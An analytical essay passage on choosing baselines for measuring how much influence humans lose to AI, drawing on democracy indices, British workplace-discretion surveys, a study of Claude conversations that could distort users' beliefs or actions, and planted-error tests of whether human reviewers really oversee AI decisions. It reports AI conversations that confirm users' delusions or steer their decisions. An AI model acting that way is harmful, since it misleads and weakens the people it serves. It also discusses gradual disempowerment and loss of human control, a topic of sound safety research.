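In the average, suffrage and elected officials count for an eighth each and the other three for a quarter each. Suppose a country scores perfectly on everything except that no woman can vote. Its suffrage score is 0.5, so the product is 0.5 and the average is about 0.94, which gives an index of 0.72. Many people would say that a country excluding half its adults deserves a much lower score. The arithmetic is defensible, but a high value in an early year can hide a large excluded group. An analyst using a year before about 1970 should show the suffrage score separately.

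V-Dem's 2022 report counted 42 liberal democracies in 2012, the most ever, but measuring from that peak is a poor reason for optimism about 2012 as a baseline. V-Dem's later reports counted 32 for 2022 and 29 for 2024. An indicator that started from 2022 would show a loss of three by 2024, while one that started from 2012 would show a loss of 13, ten of which had happened by the year ChatGPT came out.

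The picture is worse when countries are weighted by population. V-Dem's 2025 report put 72% of the world's people in autocracies, although India, which V-Dem now classes as one, accounts for about 18 of those percentage points. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned how much of the recent decline is real. They found little sign of it in measures that need no expert judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, which would explain part of the measured fall since 2012.

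So no earlier year solves the problem. The rules, scores and corporations described above were already in place during the period with the widest franchise and the most democracies.

### Freedoms before the state

Some scholars place the original loss much further back, in the first states. The American political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that people had farmed and lived in settled villages for thousands of years before states appeared in Mesopotamia, a little over 5,000 years ago. Scott thinks rulers needed farmers, especially those who grew grain. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see how much there is and take a share. Cassava is harder to tax because farmers can leave it in the ground until the collector has gone.

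In Scott's account, early states had trouble keeping their people, who faced taxes, forced labour and the diseases of crowded towns. Rulers took captives to replace those who fled or died. Scott estimates that as late as 1600, people whom no state really controlled occupied about a third of the world's land.

*The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, describes three basic freedoms that people have lost: to move away, to disobey orders, and to rearrange how their society works. Among the Wendat of what is now Ontario, chiefs could give orders, but people followed them only if persuaded. Some peoples of the North American plains gave a police force strict powers during the annual bison hunt, then split up into small bands where nobody had such authority. Graeber and Wengrow take this as evidence that people once changed their political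 arrangements deliberately, and ask how most of humanity got stuck with one.

Hardly any modern indicator covers the kind of influence people have when they can move beyond the reach of government. A citizen of Denmark in 2019 could vote, sue and strike, but everywhere she could go was under some government, and few governments would have let her settle without permission. If Graeber and Wengrow are right, people had lost this form of individual control thousands of years before anyone began scoring parole applications.

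But the evidence is thin. Scott called his own book a trespasser's report on other people's fields, and acknowledged that specialists have long disagreed about how common slavery was in the earliest Mesopotamian states. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in a 2021 review that Graeber and Wengrow often draw conclusions that go beyond the archaeological evidence. For example, they treat the absence of a palace as a sign that a city governed itself. They also rely on a French nobleman's published conversations with a Wendat statesman, Kondiaronk, which the historian David Bell, like many before him, considers largely a literary invention.

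Even read charitably, this evidence can't provide a baseline, because nobody knows what share of people in 4000 BCE were free to leave their village, or what happened to those who did. At most, the evidence makes it implausible that human influence was complete at some later date and that AI was the first thing to reduce it.

### Whether AI continues an old trend

If people have long been losing influence to states, corporations and markets, AI may just be the next stage. Runciman, Farrell and Shalizi have each stressed how machine-like these older institutions were. In the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one commenter accepted its conclusion but complained that it left out this history and so did not explain why the risk from AI is distinct.

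Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, replied that bureaucracies and corporations have needed to keep at least some people healthy and content enough to run them, and that AI removes this need. He conceded that the need never put a firm limit on how badly institutions could treat people, but said it gave people some bargaining power.

The commenter thought other limits mattered too. A corporation can only do what it can persuade people to do, it has human directors, and its staff may report it if it blatantly breaks the law. One of the paper's authors replied that they had meant to include these limits. A bureaucracy that runs on people can only take actions that humans can think of and that some human is willing to carry out.

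By then the two sides agreed on more than at the start, but they still disagreed about the past. The commenter denied that the older systems had ever been well aligned and thought that people had benefited anyway, as when economies pursued GDP and most people got richer even though inequality grew. On this view, the process is the same from beginning to end, and AI differs only in removing the last people from decisions.

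A similar argument arose in the LessWrong discussion about whether a majority could have a data centre turned off. One participant said that companies already ignore laws and power is already concentrated, and that AI has had little to do with either. Another saw AI as a continuation of technologies that process information and model people, and so help turn money into influence. The first replied that any such trend was a couple of decades old at most. Algorithmic trading and marketing came up as possible early cases. The second participant also remarked that Duvenaud would instead stress the change that comes when people are redundant.

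In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called human control over states already very weak, and he does not defend the past as a time of popular control. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to achieve growth. This is compatible with "fairly aligned," because people can get good outcomes from a state they barely control as long as it depends on them.

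But being needed protects people only when they can refuse to work, leave, or fight back. Plantation owners in the American South needed enslaved workers and treated them appallingly, and if Scott is right, so did the first kings. During the two centuries Duvenaud describes, large numbers of people also gained the legal right at least to refuse work and to leave.

Oil states offer a partial test, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its people's work and taxes. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, though it still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army. This evidence gives Duvenaud only weak support, and suggests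 established institutions might protect people for some time after a government stops needing them.

Both sides use the English aristocracy as an example. Matthew Barnett, who thinks a peaceful loss of human power to AI could be good, replied to Kulveit and colleagues that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy did so during the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. Duvenaud told Wiblin in an interview that the same story should worry us. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly had no part in a huge new source of wealth.

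Both are right about the aristocracy, but its power went to manufacturers, professionals and eventually voters. Relative influence spread to more people, and humans still made every decision that earls no longer made. If AI systems take over the decisions, everyone will lose influence as the aristocrats did.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, disputes that last step. It accepts that the need for human labour once kept cultures from drifting into forms that made people unproductive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But if AI systems own nothing, the income from their work goes to the people who own the capital, and the likely result is an extreme concentration of power. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned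 AI.

For measurement, this makes the dispute about which numbers will change. If power concentrates, relative influence falls steeply, but a small group keeps control. If nobody keeps control, even the owners' instructions stop making a difference. The human share of work and decisions falls in both cases. According to the notes, people will probably do almost none of either, which is welcome as long as the AI is competent and does what people want.

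Continuity is therefore the better description of individual control, which institutions had long been eroding and AI may erode further by the same means. Whether a clerk applies a rulebook or a program decides, what the claimant says has no effect. Duvenaud's side has the better case on human share, because the old institutions could not do without people altogether. They moved decisions from one set of people to another, or from a person to a written rule that a person applied.

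### Drawing conclusions from an earlier loss

People who point to earlier losses often want to conclude more than one thing from them, and some of the conclusions are sound.

A reference year should be called a point of comparison, not a goal, because conditions in that year were not necessarily healthy. Returning every indicator to its 2012 value would restore a world in which poor Americans rarely got policies that only they wanted, and in which computers already issued speeding fines in the Netherlands. A government that used this baseline as a target could meet it and still leave people with little say. Describing the baseline as "fairly aligned" carries that risk.

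Even if every past baseline already contains disempowerment, people can still have influence left to lose. In the invented benefits office, the rulebook removed most individual control, but the software still removed a third of what remained, and ten claimants a year lost a chance they would otherwise have had. The last part of a loss may even matter most, because a worker with only one way of resisting an employer suffers more from losing it than a worker with five suffers from losing one.

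However, a low baseline can make a further loss hard to detect. If average citizens' independent effect on policy was 0.03, no future study could find a meaningful fall in it, and an analyst who reported "no change since 2002" would mislead people. The remedy is to use a measure that can move further in both directions, such as how often the government adopts proposals with 80% support, which was about 43% of the time.

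Change since an imperfect baseline is still meaningful if both values measure the same thing in the same way. If the 43% fell to 20%, that would be important whatever one thinks of American democracy in the 1990s. The drop would be ambiguous only if the indicator's meaning had changed in between, for example because pollsters had started asking about more ambitious proposals.

A more careful version of the objection is that if influence was already falling, some of the decline after the reference year would have happened without AI. This is correct, and as with the jobs data, showing the years before the reference year helps. For example, a chart that shows the number of liberal democracies falling between 2012 and 2022 would keep people from attributing that decline to chatbots.

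Some people make the opposite mistake of inferring from the absence of revolt that the baseline was acceptable, an inference the Effective Altruism Forum essay rightly rejects. Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and most of them did not get the system shut down by complaining, perhaps because they did not know how or had no time.

### What was still close to its maximum

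Before AI, the human share of decisions was still near its maximum, but individual control and relative influence were not. Anyone with an employer, a landlord or taxes to pay had far from complete individual control. The evidence from Gilens, Page and their critics suggests that relative influence was at best moderate for middle-income Americans and low for the poor.

The human share of physical work had fallen a long way as engines replaced muscle, but employers still needed people to operate, repair and manage the machines. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the American economy stayed at about 60% for a century.

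The human share of decisions had already dropped by 2012 in areas such as card payments, news feeds, futures trading and routine fines. Elsewhere, in all three candidate years, people still wrote laws, decided court cases, chose whom to hire and produced nearly all news. In those areas an analyst can measure a fall in human share from close to 100% without first settling whether the people making the decisions in 2012 were listening to anyone else.

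## Reporting an indicator when no single year will serve

Indicators of individual control rarely start from a level as clear as 100%. An analyst usually has to use whichever years have survey data, and the result can vary several-fold depending on the starting year. The longest British series on control at work has a value for 2012 but none for 2019 or 2022, and it shows a large fall that began before 2012.

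### Control at work in Britain since 1992

Researchers have run the Skills and Employment Survey of British workers eight times since 1986, every four to seven years. In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report the 2024 results on task discretion, which means how far employees can make decisions about their immediate tasks.

Interviewers ask people how much personal influence they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. The researchers score each answer as 4 ("a great deal"), 3 ("a fair amount"), 2 ("not much") or 1 ("not much at all"), then average the four scores and round the result. An employee whose rounded score is 4 counts as having high discretion. Someone who answers "a great deal" three times and "a fair amount" once averages 3.75 and qualifies, while someone who answers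 "a great deal" once and "a fair amount" three times averages 3.25 and does not.

On this measure, 62% of employees had high discretion in 1992, 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024, according to Alan Felstead, the survey's director, in WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*. The survey reports chart the other years without printing the values. *Job Control in Britain*, by Inanc, Felstead and colleagues, prints the average score for each round up to 2012, on a scale from 0 to 3. The shares marked "about" in this table are estimates that assume the share moved in step with that score. The estimate for 2017 instead assumes a steady fall from 2012 to 2024.

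| Round | People interviewed | Average score | Employees with high discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3,855 | 2.44 | 62% |
| 1997 | 2,467 | 2.27 | About 50% |
| 2001 | 4,470 | 2.18 | About 43% |
| 2006 | 7,787 | 2.18 | About 43% |
| 2012 | 3,200 | 2.19 | 44% |
| 2017 | 3,306 | – | About 40% |
| 2024 | 2,824 | – | 34% |

The shares cover only employees aged 20 to 60, so each is based on somewhat fewer people than the table lists. The margin of error on the change between 2012 and 2024 is still only about three percentage points, and the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

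Discretion has fallen by 28 points since 1992, but nearly two-thirds of that loss (18 points) came before 2012, so a 2012 baseline shows a fall of 10. Almost all of the earlier loss happened before 2001, at about two points a year, and the fall since 2012 has been less than half as fast. Because discretion changed little between 2001 and 2012, any baseline in that period would give much the same result. This makes 2012 a safer choice for this series than for one that was changing at the time.

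The cut-off for "high" matters as much as the year. Inanc and colleagues counted everyone who averaged at least "a fair amount", and by that standard over 60% of employees had high discretion in every round, including 2012. Comparing the 2012 share in their report with the 2024 share in the latest one would show a steep fall in discretion, largely because the definition changed.

Individuals don't seem to have given up discretion to their teams, which would have been a smaller loss than giving it up altogether. Duncan Gallie, writing for IPA, a British organisation concerned with employee involvement, reports that the share of employees in teams with a significant say over their work fell from 22% in 2017 to 15% in 2024.

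### Estimating the missing years

Nobody carried out the survey in 2019 or 2022, so an analyst who wants either year as a baseline has to draw a line between 2017 and 2024:

estimated share = share in 2017 + (years since 2017 ÷ 7) × (share in 2024 − share in 2017)

The 2017 share of about 40% is an estimate, but a reasonable one. Gallie describes the change from 2017 to 2024 as a "nearly linear continuation" of the trend since 2012, and a straight line from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024 passes through about 40% in 2017. Answers to the separate questions also fit the estimate. WiredGov's *More work, less say* reports that between 2012 and 2017 the share with a great deal of influence over what tasks they do fell by three points, and the share with that much influence over how they do them fell by five.

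For 2019 the formula gives 40 + (2 ÷ 7) × (34 − 40), or about 38%. For 2022 it gives 40 + (5 ÷ 7) × (34 − 40), or about 36%.

| Starting year | Share in that year | Fall by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 62% | 28 points |
| 2012 | 44% | 10 points |
| 2017 | About 40% | About 6 points |
| 2019 | About 38%, interpolated | About 4 points |
| 2022 | About 36%, interpolated | About 2 points |

If the true figure for 2017 was 38% or 42%, the 2019 estimate moves by about a point and a half and the 2022 estimate by about half a point. This error is small. A much worse problem is that the interpolation spreads the fall evenly over seven years, so it always places two-sevenths of it after 2022, regardless of when the fall actually happened.

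Suppose discretion stayed at 40% until ChatGPT came out and then dropped to 34% in a year and a half. The survey results would be the same if it had dropped to 34% during the pandemic and stayed there, even though the whole six-point drop would then have come before the release. No calculation using only the 2017 and 2024 rounds can distinguish these histories, and interpolating between the rounds would give the same smooth line for both.

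A 2022 round would have been of limited help. Interviewing for the 2024 round ran from September 2023 to July 2024, so even the last interviews took place only about 20 months after ChatGPT's release. Reliably detecting a two-point change would take around 9,000 people in each round, roughly three times the number interviewed in 2024.

### The online interviews added in 2024

The 2024 round was the first to include an online survey, which ran alongside the usual interviews in people's homes. WISERD, the Welsh research institute that hosts the project's website, reports 2,650 online interviews. Adding them would nearly double the sample but would change what the series measures.

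*Skills and Employment Survey 2024* (Butt, Jessop and colleagues, 2025) compared home interviews in Great Britain with answers from members of a standing online panel. The two groups' answers differed by an average of three percentage points or more on 161 of 312 questions, and by five or more on 67. Adjusting for the kinds of people in each sample made little difference. Online respondents usually answered less positively on questions where people might want to give a good impression, probably because no interviewer was there. If that applies to task discretion, mixing the two sets of answers in 2024 would have exaggerated the fall since 2012.

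Gallie and colleagues avoided this by using only the home interviews, so the online panel does not affect the 34% figure, but other changes might. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report in *Participation at Work in Britain* that only 32% of the people selected in 2024 took part, compared with 50% in 2017. Interviewers could also question two people at an address instead of one. The researchers weighted the results by age, sex, occupation, education and other characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for differences the survey did not record. For example, if people with little control over their working day were also too busy to be interviewed, the true share in 2024 could be below 34%.

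A low response rate doesn't always mean a worse sample. Only about 5% of the people originally approached for the online panel completed the survey, yet before the final weighting they matched the workforce better on age, region and education than the people interviewed at home did.

### Whether AI reduced discretion

About four of the ten points lost since 2012 were lost by 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. The decline continued at about the same pace from 2017 to 2024, as one would expect if the cause had not changed, though most of that period also came before the release.

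Henseke, Davies and colleagues, in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, used the 2024 round to find out who worked with AI. The share of workers using software that contains AI rose from 15% in the third quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second quarter of 2024, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the first figure comes from the very start of the interviewing. AI use was highest among the best paid, at nearly half of the top tenth, and was higher among men than women.

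Discretion fell most sharply among associate professionals (technicians, for example), caring staff and sales staff, and more among women than men. Apart from some of the associate professionals, these groups were mostly not the ones using AI. This is fairly good evidence that the AI tools employees use themselves did not cause most of the fall, but weaker evidence about AI that managers use. If a program plans a care worker's visits, she might lose control of her day and still answer truthfully that her own job does not involve AI. The questionnaire also did not define "artificial intelligence", and some people may not know that a program they use contains it.

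Henseke and colleagues tested whether new technology went together with job cuts. The two were linked in earlier rounds, most strongly in 2017, but the link had virtually disappeared by 2024. They did not test whether AI explains the loss of discretion, and Gallie calls for research into why employers have allowed it to fall. For now, the series shows that British employees lost control over their tasks both before and after 2012, but not how much of the recent loss, if any, is due to AI.

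### Measuring conversations with Claude

A measure designed around AI can be much more specific about what AI does, but it cannot have a pre-AI value. The clearest example is *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as disempowered in a particular situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition is closest to individual control, but it leaves out how much power a person's circumstances give her, so a prisoner could count as fully empowered.

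A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly graded the potential for disempowerment. They graded the potential to distort beliefs as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, the potential was severe if users systematically left moral questions to the AI, and for actions, if they handed over many decisions in different parts of their lives. The researchers separately graded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence on it and personal vulnerability.

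One Claude model screened out conversations with no real bearing on the question, such as technical work, and a second graded the rest. Anthropic summarises the approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

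More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a "mild" from the model and a "moderate" from the human would count as a match. The severe rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers use as an illustration, about 76,000 conversations would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

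The overall rate also depends heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. If many programmers switched to another company's assistant, Claude's overall rate would rise even if no conversation got worse.

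Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed a user acting in a way that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message have no particular reason to go back and tell the AI.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers instead studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took several months, so their release cannot be the whole explanation. Riskier topics became more common, but the rates also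 rose within those topics.

The people who rate conversations may also have changed. If Claude made fewer simple mistakes over the year, fewer people would have complained about them, and conversations about personal troubles would have made up a larger share of the remaining feedback. The researchers could not separate these causes. The trend is therefore suggestive evidence about people who rate conversations, but weak evidence about Claude's users as a whole.

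We cannot tell from any of this whether people are more disempowered than in 2012 or 2019, because nobody recorded the conversations people had then with friends, doctors or fortune-tellers instead of an AI. A friend can also insist that someone's partner is a narcissist, or dictate a break-up message, so to know whether Claude makes things worse, we would need to know how often such advice misled people before. A randomised trial, which Anthropic lists among useful next steps, could partly make up for the missing records by comparing people who use an AI assistant for personal decisions with similar people who do not.

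### Planted errors

In the rated conversations, users gave more thumbs up than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. People may therefore not notice a loss of control while it is happening, so asking them about it is not enough. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes a more direct test for people who oversee AI systems, which is to send them cases they ought to flag.

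Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff at a benefits office approve decisions drafted by an AI system. Over a month, the office mixes 100 decisions that it knows to be wrong into 5,000 real ones, without telling the staff which they are. The staff stop 40 of them:

catch rate = planted errors stopped ÷ planted errors sent = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%

The office should also count how many correct decisions the staff reject. If they reject one in ten, they would have stopped about ten of the 100 planted errors by rejecting decisions at random, so only about 30 of the 40 they stopped reflect scrutiny. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

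Interpreting this result doesn't require a past year for comparison. Reviewers are a real check on the system if they catch every planted error, but not if they catch no more than they would by chance. The share of decisions with a human signature would be 100% in both cases. Airports use a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them.

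The test has to resemble the real work. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so planting many would make reviewers look more alert than they normally are. Some of the planted cases should be copies of real errors that staff missed and that came to light later, for example on appeal, so that the test includes failures its designers didn't expect. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had also handled failed on review. Mixing in claims from people known to be innocent might have exposed that weakness within weeks.

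A reader of the forum post pointed out that institutions can be slow to respond even to failures that staff identify correctly. The office should therefore follow each planted case until somebody corrects the decision, and record how long that takes. It should also make sure that no real claimant loses money because of the exercise. If staff stop 40 wrong decisions but their managers restore 30 of them, the catch rate greatly overstates how much control the people in the office have.

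The post also mentions being less able to predict what a system will do as a sign of disempowerment, and an analyst can test this without old data. The office could show staff some new claims, ask them to predict what the AI system will decide, and count how often they are right. Staff who can't do better than chance will struggle to know when to step in.

### Rules for reporting the result

Most indicators still need a comparison with the past, and the analyst should choose the starting years before seeing the results. Otherwise the analyst could easily pick the year that gives the preferred answer. The British survey also asks employees how much say they have in wider decisions that affect their work. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of say was 37% in 2001, 26% in 2012, 30% in 2017 and 28% in 2024. The 2024 figure is therefore nine points lower than in 2001, two points higher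 than in 2012 and two points lower than in 2017. The analyst should also choose the indicator in advance. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of employees whose managers held meetings to hear their views rose from 65% to 74%, while the share with a great deal or quite a lot of say fell.

An analyst working with an old series has often seen the numbers before choosing the starting years. She can still write down her reasons for each year, using the tests of timing, measurement, normality and meaning, and state that she already knew the results.

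Each area needs its own onset date. A single date would count the early effects of AI on news feeds as normal, and would add years of unrelated change to a measure of who writes text. For control at work, onset could be defined as when a tenth of workers used AI. Based on Henseke and colleagues' figures, Britain had reached that level by September 2023 at the latest, so the 2017 survey round is the last that is clearly early enough. A comparison with 2017 would also include several years of change that had nothing to do with AI, including the pandemic.

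The analyst should then report the change from several starting years side by side, along with every value in the series, so that readers don't mistake an old trend for a new one. Someone who sees only the ten-point fall since 2012 could easily blame AI, but is less likely to after seeing that discretion fell twice as fast in the 1990s. Interpolated values should look different from measured ones on a chart, perhaps as hollow points on a dotted line, so that nobody takes a smooth line through 2022 as evidence that nothing changed that year.

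Stating the earlier losses also keeps readers from assuming that people had full control in the baseline year. An analyst could report that 34% of British employees had a great deal of influence over their tasks in 2024, down from 44% in 2012 and 62% in 1992. It also helps to give each fall as a proportion of the starting share. The ten points lost since 2012 were 23% of that year's share, not far below the 29% lost over the previous twenty years.

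Researchers should record today's values carefully enough for someone to repeat the measurement in 2035. That means keeping the exact questions, the cut-offs, the way people answered and, where the law and privacy allow, the individual answers. *Who's in Charge?* published its grading instructions, so other companies can apply them to their own assistants. But a newer model may grade more strictly than the original grader, so someone should run both on the same conversations before retiring the old one.

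The parallel surveys in 2024 served the same purpose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 34% of people interviewed at home had high discretion in 2024, compared with 30% of those who answered online. If the next round is entirely online and finds 29%, the share has fallen by one point. Without the online figure from 2024, it would appear to have fallen by five.
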